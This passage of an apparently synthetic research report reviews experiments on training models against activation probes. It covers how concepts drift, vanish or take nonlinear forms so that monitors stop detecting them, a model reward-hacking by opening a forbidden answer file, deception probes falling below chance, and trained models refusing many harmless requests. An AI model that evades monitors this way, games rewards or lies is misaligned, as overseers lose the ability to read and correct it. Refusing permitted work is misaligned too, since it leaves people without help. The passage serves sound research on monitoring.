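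The alternative is to change what training rewards the model for learning. Preventative steering does this when the added vector produces as much of the trait as the model needs to fit the data, so training doesn't push the model to rebuild the trait elsewhere. Projection can also work if the model can fit the data without the concept. In the pronoun task used to test CAFT, for example, the model could reach a low loss without the stereotype because grammar alone was enough to choose the right word.

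The rule is sound but limited, because changing the loss doesn't guarantee that the concept stays where it was. Fel and colleagues' penalties are part of the loss and don't block any updates. In their pictures, the bird predicted the label as well as the background did, so the model could satisfy both the task and the penalty by using the bird. The direction representing the background still moved when they kept the penalized direction fixed.

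Goodfire also suggests using different interpretability tools for training and testing. Training tools run at every step, so they need to use little compute. Testing happens once before release, so it can use tools that require more compute, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire acknowledges that this approach is weaker when the tools share assumptions, as they can. If both tools look for concepts along single directions, neither will detect a concept that is no longer readable along any direction.

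### Saying where a concept should go

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about the anchoring method, argues that the objection doesn't apply to anchoring. The loss only encourages a model that represents red to do so in a certain place. It never penalizes the model for representing red, so there should be no pressure to hide it.

This is right about the anchor term alone. It pulls labelled examples towards the chosen direction, and no example gets a lower loss by moving away from it. But the version that makes permanent removal possible also has an anti-subspace term, which pushes every example off the red axis, including red ones. Pure red gets a label only 8% of the time. Let $c$ be the position of its code along the red axis, where 1 means perfectly aligned. If both terms had a weight of 1, the average loss for pure red from these two terms would be

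$$0.08\,(1 - c) + c^2$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.04$, so red would end up almost entirely off its own axis. Fraser and Wielopolski avoid this by reducing the anti-subspace weight to almost nothing halfway through training. While the term is strong, however, it does push red out of the place a monitor would read. Nothing in it discourages a copy of red elsewhere.

The claim also applies only to the training that anchors the concept. If a developer later penalized the model for activity along the anchored direction, training could move the concept away from that direction, as it could with any other probe used in the loss.

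### The background drifts to a new direction

When Fel and colleagues let training change DINOv2's own layers in their bird experiments, the original direction separating water from land stopped detecting the background in some runs. They identify three reasons: drift, erasure and nonlinear encoding. They call all three "circumvention" and avoid "obfuscation", which suggests an intention to conceal, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way lowers the loss.

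Drift is the simplest of the three. Without a penalty, the difference of means between water and land backgrounds hardly moved during training. With a penalty on the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the model came to represent the background along a new direction that the penalty didn't cover.

The remedy is to recompute the direction periodically from the current model and apply the penalty to the new direction. Fel and colleagues tried this every 50, 500 and 5,000 steps with the gradient-times-input penalty at the last layer. Each update sharply reduced both the strength of the background in the activations and the model's use of it. When updates were far apart, both could increase again before the next one. With updates every 50 steps, the penalty stayed aligned with the concept as it moved, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% after the first update and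 stayed there.

This is good evidence that refreshing makes the penalty more effective, but it isn't evidence that refreshing keeps the background readable, because the difference between the two averages shrank each time. At the last layer, the most accurate penalties brought the original probe's AUROC close to 0.5, while the penalties on the plain gradient and on added noise left it near 1.0.

### The background disappears from the layer

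Fel and colleagues tracked the average activation for each of the four combinations of bird and background. Under the gradient penalty, the four averages moved but stayed separate. Under gradient times input with refreshing, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged within each kind of bird. A refitted nonlinear probe also failed to recover the background, which suggests that the last layer no longer contained that information.

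As described earlier, the gradient-times-input penalty reaches zero if either $g$, the readout's weight on the concept, or $a$, the size of the concept in the activation, does. To see which of them vanishes, ignore the task and let training reduce $\tfrac{1}{2}(ga)^2$ in very small steps, with the gradient that reaches $a$ multiplied by a number $\rho$:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = -g a^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = -\rho\, g^2 a$$

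The quantity $a^2 - \rho g^2$ then stays constant. If $g$ starts at 2 and $a$ at 0.5, it equals $0.25 - 4\rho$. If $\rho$ is below 1/16, this is positive, so $a$ can't reach zero. $g$ reaches zero instead, and the model stops using the concept, which remains readable. If $\rho$ is above 1/16, $a$ reaches zero first and the concept is erased.

Fel and colleagues ran this experiment on the real model and found a similar abrupt switch. When $\rho$ was small, the original probe identified the background as well as it did after ordinary training, but past a critical value of $\rho$, it failed. Stronger penalties lowered this critical value. The two equations can't explain that effect because they leave out the task.

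In these equations, $g$ ends at about 1.94 under the ordinary penalty ($\rho = 1$), so the readout would still respond strongly to the concept. If later training brought the concept back into the activations, the model would immediately start relying on it again. Setting $\rho$ to zero with the stopgrad function removes the model's dependence on the concept.

### The background takes a form that no linear probe can read

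Fel and colleagues saw the last change when they applied erasure methods at the ninth block of layers. One of them, LEACE, adjusts the activations so that their average is the same whether or not a concept is present, which should prevent a linear probe from detecting the concept. Afterwards, the original linear probe had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted one had 0.59. But a nonlinear probe at the same layer stayed above 0.98, and the linear probes worked again within two layers.

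An example with two numbers shows how this is possible. Let $c$ be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, let $u$ be 1 or −1 at random, and let the activation be

$$z = (u,\; c \cdot u)$$

| Concept $c$ | Random $u$ | Activation $z$ | $\lvert z_1 + z_2 \rvert - \lvert z_1 - z_2 \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | (1, −1) | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, 1) | −2 |

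The average activation is (0, 0) whether or not the concept is present, so the difference of means is zero. A linear probe with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives the two positive examples the scores $w_1 + w_2$ and $-(w_1 + w_2)$, and the two negative examples $w_1 - w_2$ and $-(w_1 - w_2)$. Each class's scores are centred on zero, so the class with the wider spread has both the highest and the lowest score, and the probe ranks exactly half of the positive–negative pairs correctly. Every linear probe therefore has an AUROC of 0.5.

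Yet the formula in the last column equals $2c$ and recovers the concept perfectly. A network can easily compute it. A ReLU unit is a common kind of neuron that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and

$$\lvert x \rvert = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

so four ReLU units and a weighted sum are enough. After one such layer, the concept again lies along a direction that a linear probe can read.

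In the example, the two numbers agree when the concept is present and disagree when it is absent. Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern in DINOv2 after LEACE. The land and water activations had the same average but spread out in different directions. This shows that the remaining information was in how the numbers vary together, but it doesn't show that DINOv2 used exactly the formula in the example.

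A network doesn't need any special training to contain such a code. Suppose a ReLU unit adds an ordinary feature $a$ and the concept $b$, each of which is 1 or −1. Its output is 2 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which can also be written as

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + a + b + ab)$$

Erasing everything that varies linearly with the concept removes the term $b$ but leaves the product $ab$. Anything with access to $a$ can recover $b$ from that product. In a small network that Fel and colleagues built to study this, a nonlinear probe could read the concept almost perfectly after the first erasure, before any further training. Training then strengthened this encoding, and the next layer learned to use it.

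### Five levels of monitoring

These changes defeat different detectors, so Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each relaxing one more restriction on the original monitor.

| Level | Detector | What it can still find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | A concept that the old weights still separate |
| 2 | A linear probe refitted at the same layer | A concept that has drifted to a new direction |
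| 3 | A nonlinear probe fitted at the same layer | A concept in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer of the same model | A concept missing from this layer, or one that later layers have made linear again |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | A concept visible in the text or picture |

Levels 1 and 2 are the original and refitted probes used throughout this report. After LEACE, levels 1 and 2 failed to detect the background, but levels 3 and 4 detected it. After erasure with the gradient-times-input penalty, levels 1 to 3 all failed to detect it. A test at level 4 would show whether an earlier layer still represented the background.

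Detectors at the higher levels find more, but their success is weaker evidence about the model. A detector at level 5 might recognize water in a picture that the first model represents only as a bird, so its success doesn't show that the first model represents the water at all. A flexible probe at level 3 can also find information that the model can't use. Above level 1, the overseer also has to notice that the old monitor has failed before looking for a new one.

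Fel and colleagues don't claim the list of changes is complete. A model could spread a concept over several layers or tokens. It could also encode the concept in a combination of three or more features, which a probe that only checks pairs would miss.

### When drift is fast and when it is slow

To explain the speed of drift, Fel and colleagues analyse a simple linear network in which a fixed projection has just removed a concept. The essential part fits in one dimension. Suppose the correct output is an ordinary feature plus $\beta$ times the concept, and the network already handles the ordinary feature. Let $k$ be how strongly the earlier layers write the concept into a direction that survives the projection, and $w$ the weight with which the later layers read that direction. If the concept has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, training on the squared error changes $k$ at each step by

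$$\Delta k = \eta\, w\,(\beta - wk)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the part of the error that still varies with the concept. It equals $\beta$ immediately after the projection, when $k$ is zero, so the rebuilding starts at once.

With $w = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.1, $k$ reaches 0.05 after one step and 0.33 after ten. With a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches only 0.05 after ten steps. Drift is therefore fast when the learning rate is high, when the later layers read the surviving direction strongly, and when the projection has removed something the task needs. It is slow in a network whose errors no longer vary with the concept.

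This also makes Goodfire's exception more precise. The data require a concept if the error would still vary with it after the model had learned everything else. In the pirate text, only the style predicts the pirate words, so training keeps rebuilding the concept until it is back. In the bird pictures, the error stops varying with the background once the model has learned to use the bird. Drift should then stop too, but the representation of the background may already have moved too far for the original probe to detect it.

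In a residual network, the same signal reaches every block before the projection. The part of the last block's output along the removed direction gets no gradient and doesn't change, but all the earlier blocks can start writing the concept in a new direction. This fits the sycophancy experiment described earlier, in which most of the useful change was in the few blocks just before the penalized layer.

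The concept returns along a direction that the later layers already read, which is where the ordinary features are. If a developer refits the projection soon afterward, the new projection removes some of those features too. Refitting also increases the error again, and the larger error drives the next round of drift.

### Refreshing too often

A nonlinear code grows slowly at first because no later layer can decode it yet, so the gradient that would strengthen it is close to zero. Drift needs no new decoder, so it normally happens faster. But each time a developer refits a linear erasure, it resets the linear form of the concept to zero and leaves the nonlinear code to keep growing.

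Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one ReLU block before the erasure and one after it, trained for 6,000 steps. The table shows the fraction of the concept's variation that a linear probe could explain, and the model's accuracy immediately after a new erasure. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the concept and 0.652 without it.

| How often they refitted the erasure | Linear probe | Accuracy after a new erasure |
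|---|---|---|
| Every 20 steps or less often | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 |
| Every 10 steps or more often | at most 0.014 | 0.80 |

With slow refitting, the model relied on a linear form of the concept that any new probe could find. A new erasure removed this form along with some of the ordinary features, so accuracy fell below 0.652. With fast refitting, the linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear probe explained 99% of the variation, and the model was as accurate as it would have been without erasure. An overseer who relied on linear probes would have concluded that the concept was gone while the model was still making full use of it.

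The code helps only if a later part of the network can decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed the block after the erasure and refitted every 10 steps, a nonlinear probe still explained 93% of the variation, but accuracy fell to 0.50. So if a nonlinear probe finds a concept in a final layer with a linear readout, the concept may not affect the output. The same finding in the middle of a network is a reason for concern, because later layers may be able to decode the concept.

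This supports Nanda's prediction about refitting, but only for erasure, and only from a single run of a very small network. Refitting alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because Fel and colleagues refreshed the direction of their reliance penalties every 100 steps in the bird experiments, and the original probe at the ninth block still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 with every penalty. A reliance penalty can leave the background in the activations, whereas erasure removes its linear form from everything the later layers receive. Step counts also aren't comparable between the two networks, since the speed of drift depends on the learning rate and the remaining error.

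Drift can show up within a few steps, while a nonlinear code can take much longer to become useful to the model. A monitor that still works after a short trial may therefore fail in a longer run with the same settings.

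## What monitors could still read after training

The erased and nonlinear representations in the previous section came from image models and very small networks. Experiments on language models have so far found milder effects. Training can make the original probe nearly useless, but a probe refitted on the trained model usually works about as well as the original did before training. How much worse the original probe performs depends mostly on whether training can directly change the activations it scores.

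### Probes as the only guide to good behaviour

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a team at ETH Zurich and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen trained language models with nothing but probes to indicate which answers were bad. At each step, the model answers 16 prompts, half of which ask for something harmful or, in the honesty experiments, invite a lie. A probe gives every token of the answer a score $z$, which is positive if the activation looks harmful or dishonest. The loss is

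$$L = \text{average of } \max(0,\; 1 + z) + \beta\,\text{KL}$$

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the average, a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, and a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The second term protects the model's general ability. It uses KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from those of the original model. Its weight $\beta$ was 4 or 16, depending on the model. The gradient passes back through the probe into the model.

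For harmfulness, Libon and colleagues used two models that comply with harmful requests: an 8-billion-parameter Llama whose refusals they had removed, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral that never learned to refuse. For honesty, they used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. They compared frozen probes, which kept their original weights, with probes that they updated after every training step, using the current model's activations on the same labelled texts. In some runs, they used a group of probes that flagged a token if any one probe did.

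The frozen probes failed. Their part of the loss fell to zero, but the models' answers to harmful requests still scored above 0.40 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had lowered the probe's scores for both harmful and harmless text until the harmful text fell below the threshold. Suppose three harmful texts score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmless ones score −3, −2 and −1. Subtracting 4 from every score puts all the harmful texts below a threshold of 0, but each still outscores every harmless one, so the AUROC stays at 1.0 and can't reveal this kind of failure.

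When probes are updated, a shift like this helps only until the next update finds the new boundary. Harmfulness fell much further. The Qwen model's honesty score, measured on 100 prompts that pressure the model to contradict its beliefs, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a group of linear probes.

From each run, the researchers kept the best-behaved checkpoint among those with at least 95% of the original model's average score on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following. The tests had 485 questions in total, too few to measure a loss of a few percent precisely. They also didn't detect a more obvious problem with the models trained against harmfulness, which almost never refused but gave many garbled answers, especially Mistral. One of these models, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas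 as a "bomb dish". The loss penalizes harmful-looking activations but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. The honesty training had no such effect, and the Qwen model's answers stayed coherent.

### What the refitted probes recovered

After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes at every layer and reported the best AUROC on text the probes had not seen. The table covers training with updated probes.

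| Model and concept | Original model | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Refitted probes also did well after training against a frozen linear probe, at 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, so the models still represented harmfulness in both cases. This counts against Nanda's prediction that updating a probe during training is more dangerous than freezing it. A third version, in which the researchers fitted a completely new probe after every step, gives the prediction a little support because some later layers became harder to monitor, though harmfulness remained readable at the best layer.

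These tests used answers from existing datasets or from the original model. They show that a trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text that it reads, but a monitor in use has to judge text that the trained model writes. The researchers also ran a refitted probe on an answer in which the trained Llama model had turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe. The probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". They take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe might just be reacting to alarming words. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, counting words worked nearly as well as probing.

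The dishonesty scores also depend heavily on the kind of lie. The scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are for lies the model was instructed to tell. On the prompts that pressure a model into lying, which look more like deception in real use, a new probe scored only 0.73 on the original Qwen model and 0.72 or 0.69 after training. Training lowered the score only slightly, but it was already low.

### Blocking the gradient through the probe

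Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiments on the same two models and also measured the original probe. When the gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not they kept refitting the probe used in training. A newly fitted linear probe still reached 0.84–0.86. When they used the same probe only to set a reward, with no gradient through its score, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86.

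To see why, suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, the probe gives that answer a score of $s$, and all other answers score 0. The average penalty is $J = ps$, and a small change in it has two parts:

$$dJ = s\,dp + p\,ds$$

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p = 0.5$, a probe gives that answer a score of $s = 2$, and the penalty is their product, 1. Halving either $p$ or $s$ reduces the penalty to 0.5. Halving $p$ makes the model safer, but halving $s$ leaves it just as likely to give the harmful answer. Blocking the gradient through the probe removes the term that directly trains the model to lower $s$. Training can still change $s$ indirectly, because the weights that determine the text also produce the activations the probe reads.

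Fel and colleagues isolated the effect of this gradient in one experiment. They started with a penalty that reached the model only through the probabilities of its words, then added the loss of a fixed probe on the model's own activations. Adding this loss lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 to 0.67 on Mistral, and by 0.10 to 0.74 on Llama.

Longer training made the damage worse. After 400 updates on Mistral with the gradient passing through, the original probe scored 0.30, meaning it ranked harmful answers below harmless ones in 70% of pairs. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83–0.87 at every layer tested, and nonlinear probes did only 0.02–0.04 better, so there was little sign of the nonlinear codes that appeared in the small networks. Using an original probe from another layer would often not have helped. The loss was applied at layer 19, but the original probes had lost accuracy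 from about layer 6 onward because the gradient passes through those layers too. These harmfulness results come from one run per setting.

### A model that gains by cheating

The same contrast appeared when cheating earned a higher reward. Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning to combine given numbers to reach a target. They gave the model only a range for the target in the prompt and instructed it not to open a separate file containing the exact value. With ordinary training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

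Penalties based on probe scores nearly eliminated the model's use of the file, and by the end of training it solved 96–98% of puzzles without it. It could do this because the target was always the lowest number in the range, a pattern it could learn. The effect carried over to chess puzzles the model had not trained on, where it opened a forbidden solution file in at most 0.4% of puzzles, compared with 30% before training.

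The model stopped cheating whether or not the gradient passed through the probe, so its behaviour could not show whether the monitor still worked. The table compares the two experiments, using AUROC for harmfulness and balanced accuracy for opening the file. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. Chance is 0.5 on both measures.

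| Concept | Original probe before training | Original probe, gradient through it | Original probe, gradient blocked | Refitted probe, gradient through the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Opening the forbidden file | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Blocking the gradient clearly helped with the forbidden file, but the original probe still made several times as many errors as before. A developer would have to refit it to restore its accuracy.

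The reliance penalty on sycophancy caused a smaller drop in the original detector's AUROC, from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe remained perfect throughout. But the test was easy, because the replies came from ten templates, such as "I stand corrected" and "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response", and a probe could separate them by their wording.

### A frozen probe and a frozen copy

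Libon and colleagues found that frozen probes fail, while Fel and colleagues got their lowest harmfulness scores with a frozen reader. The results are compatible because the two teams froze different things. Libon's team froze only the probe's weights, so the model kept producing new activations, and the gradient could change them until the probe stopped reacting. When Fel's team tried this setup, harmfulness also stayed high, at 0.53–0.62.

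Fel's team then froze a whole copy of the initial model. The copy processes each of the trained model's answers, and a difference-of-means direction in the copy's activations determines the reward. Training can't change how the copy represents a text, so the trained model can only get a better reward by writing something different. The table shows Mistral results for each method's best checkpoint among those that kept at least 95% of general ability and answered at least 80% of one set of harmless requests. The column for harmless requests uses prompts that played no part in choosing the checkpoints.

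| Training | Harmfulness | Harmless requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO on the text of answers | 0.25 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Updated probe, gradient through it | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

Training with the frozen copy produced the safest model and nearly preserved the original monitor, but the model refused a third of the harmless requests. On Llama it refused fewer, answering 81% of them, compared with 86% with the updated probe. Fel's team also tuned more settings for its own method than for the updated probe, which may explain some of that method's advantage.

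The original probe's AUROC stayed just as high when the researchers kept refitting the direction on the changing model, with the gradient blocked, so freezing the copy isn't what protects the monitor. The frozen copy does prevent changes in the trained model's activations from affecting the reward, but training can still raise the reward by changing the text. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, harmfulness was still 0.01 and the original probe still worked, but answers to harmful requests had turned into long moralizing passages or strings of refusals. Mistral answered only 40% of harmless requests, and Llama only 58%.

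A frozen copy also receives only the text as input. If the trained model gives an innocent-looking answer for a dishonest reason, that reason might be readable in the model's activations, but the copy has no access to them. The copy is therefore closer to a good text classifier than to a monitor of the trained model's own state.

Training on text alone can also make monitors less accurate. DPO left the original harmfulness probe almost intact in the table above, but Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found that when a classifier guided DPO to reduce toxic language, the accuracy of probes kept out of training fell severely. Those held-out probes remained accurate when other probes guided DPO instead. Using probes to guide training had no such advantage in supervised fine-tuning.

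### Probes after ordinary updates

Developers also update models for reasons unrelated to monitoring. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model. The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from the mean activation on safe prompts to the mean on unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°.

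A direction can turn this far without making a probe worse because the probe reads only one component of the activation. Suppose harmless prompts average (0, 0), harmful prompts average (2, 0), and the probe reads only the first number. If training moves the harmful average to (2, 1), the difference of means turns by 27°, but the probe still scores the harmless average 0 and the harmful average 2. In the harmfulness experiments by Fel and colleagues, the direction turned by about 50° on Mistral under the frozen copy's reward, while the original probe stayed at 0.84. An overseer therefore has to test the old probe directly, because the angle is a poor predictor of whether the probe still works.

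A probe's alarm rate can change even when its AUROC stays stable. Tsatsos tested the probes on a second set of prompts at their default threshold. On the base models, they flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, and on the reasoning models the same probes flagged 38–68%.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is less encouraging. Duan fitted four kinds of probes on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then tested them after common updates. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, did almost no damage to the probes. But fine-tuning with LoRA lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests, and in 54% when the model was also quantized. After fine-tuning, the probe's AUROC was below 0.70 in about one test in seven.

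The two studies agree more closely than these figures suggest. Duan's results varied greatly by concept. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with only 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. The latter used XSTest, the same collection of prompts Tsatsos trained on. Probes for that distinction seem to keep working well after updates, but probes for other concepts may not.

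Most of the damage was drift, since refitting the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in a sample of cases. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the mapped activations. By Duan's criterion, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. A probe needed only to regain half of its lost performance or score above 0.70 to count as repaired, but the recoveries reported for personal information and harmfulness were nearly complete.

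*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids the need for a map by describing each input by the angles between its activations and those of a few hundred reference examples. A probe fitted to these angles can then be used on another model that has processed the same examples, even one of a different size. In the paper's main tests, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance on average, and probes of this kind also survived fine-tuning better than standard ones. But a probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct scored only about 0.52 when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while one fitted to that model reached 0.79, so the model's activations contained information that the transferred probe could not use.

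Neither study tested its repairs on a model trained against the probe. A map learned from unlabelled prompts should help if training has moved all activations in a regular way. It is less certain to help if training has specifically changed how the model represents harmful text, because ordinary prompts may show little of that change.

### Making a variable readable without choosing a place

Training can also make a variable easier to read. In a small experiment from 2026, transformers had to navigate a grid without seeing their position, so they had to keep track of it using only their own moves and the pattern of nearby walls. Some models were trained only to predict the next token, and others were also trained to predict further ahead. The extra objective raised a linear probe's score for reading the exact position from about 0.71 to 0.95.

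A strong nonlinear probe could not recover the position from the ordinary models either, so predicting ahead had made the models represent more information, not just made existing information easier to read. Several versions of the objective worked about equally well. Unlike with the fenced dimensions, nobody chose where the models would represent the position, so an overseer still has to fit a probe to find it. The method also requires the variable to be useful for prediction. Position meets this requirement, and the model has no incentive to hide it.

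### Concepts that training gives a model reason to hide

Many of the reassuring results concern concepts like this. Neither the ordinary updates nor the predict-ahead training penalized a model for being detected. The sycophancy penalty discouraged the model from using a concept but did not penalize recognizing it.

The harmfulness, toxicity and honesty experiments did reward lower readings, and so did the experiment with the forbidden file. The forbidden-file experiment is the clearest test, because cheating raised the model's reward and detection lowered it. Even there, a log of the model's actions shows whether it opened the file, just as harmful and toxic language is visible in the text. An activation monitor matters most when nothing else reveals the behaviour, and these experiments contain few such cases.

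Training can make a deception probe fail even when the probe plays no part in training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which deception probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 across four models, below chance, after reinforcement learning that had never optimized against the probes. But a probe can score low even if the model has not hidden the information. If a truth probe is fitted only on examples where the model answers honestly, the true answer is always the one the model is about to give. The probe may then learn to detect the model's intended answer instead of the true one, in which case it will be wrong whenever the model lies.

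*The Truth Was Never Gone* supports this explanation. At the final layer, probes fitted only on honest answers scored near zero, while probes fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive answers reached 1.000. The mixed probes worked even on a model that had learned to answer falsely for reward. In that experiment, the truth was still linearly readable, and the original probe had been a poor detector of it from the start.

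### What refitting requires

Refitting requires examples of the behaviour, which are easier to get for some concepts than for others. A text that explains how to make a weapon is harmful whichever model processes it, so Libon and colleagues could reuse the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers after every step by running them through the current model and recording the new activations.

Deception is different because the label depends on the model. Running an old lie through a new model shows how the new model represents a lie it didn't tell. To learn how the model represents its own lies, an overseer has to catch it lying or instruct it to lie. The results for Qwen suggest that a probe fitted on instructed lies can miss many of those told under pressure. The label-free repairs don't avoid this problem, since they preserve whatever the original probe detected, including its mistakes.

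The model's behaviour may also give the overseer no reason to suspect the old probe. In the forbidden-file experiment, the behaviour really had improved while the probe failed. Duan therefore recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning, and offers a way to predict which are most likely to have failed so that an overseer can check those first.

A monitor for harmful text is easy to retest. A developer can keep a set of labelled examples out of training, run them through each new version of the model, and compare both the AUROC and the number of alarms at the old threshold. Running the same test on a deception monitor requires recent, confirmed lies from the model itself, which are the examples an overseer is least likely to have if the monitor has stopped working.
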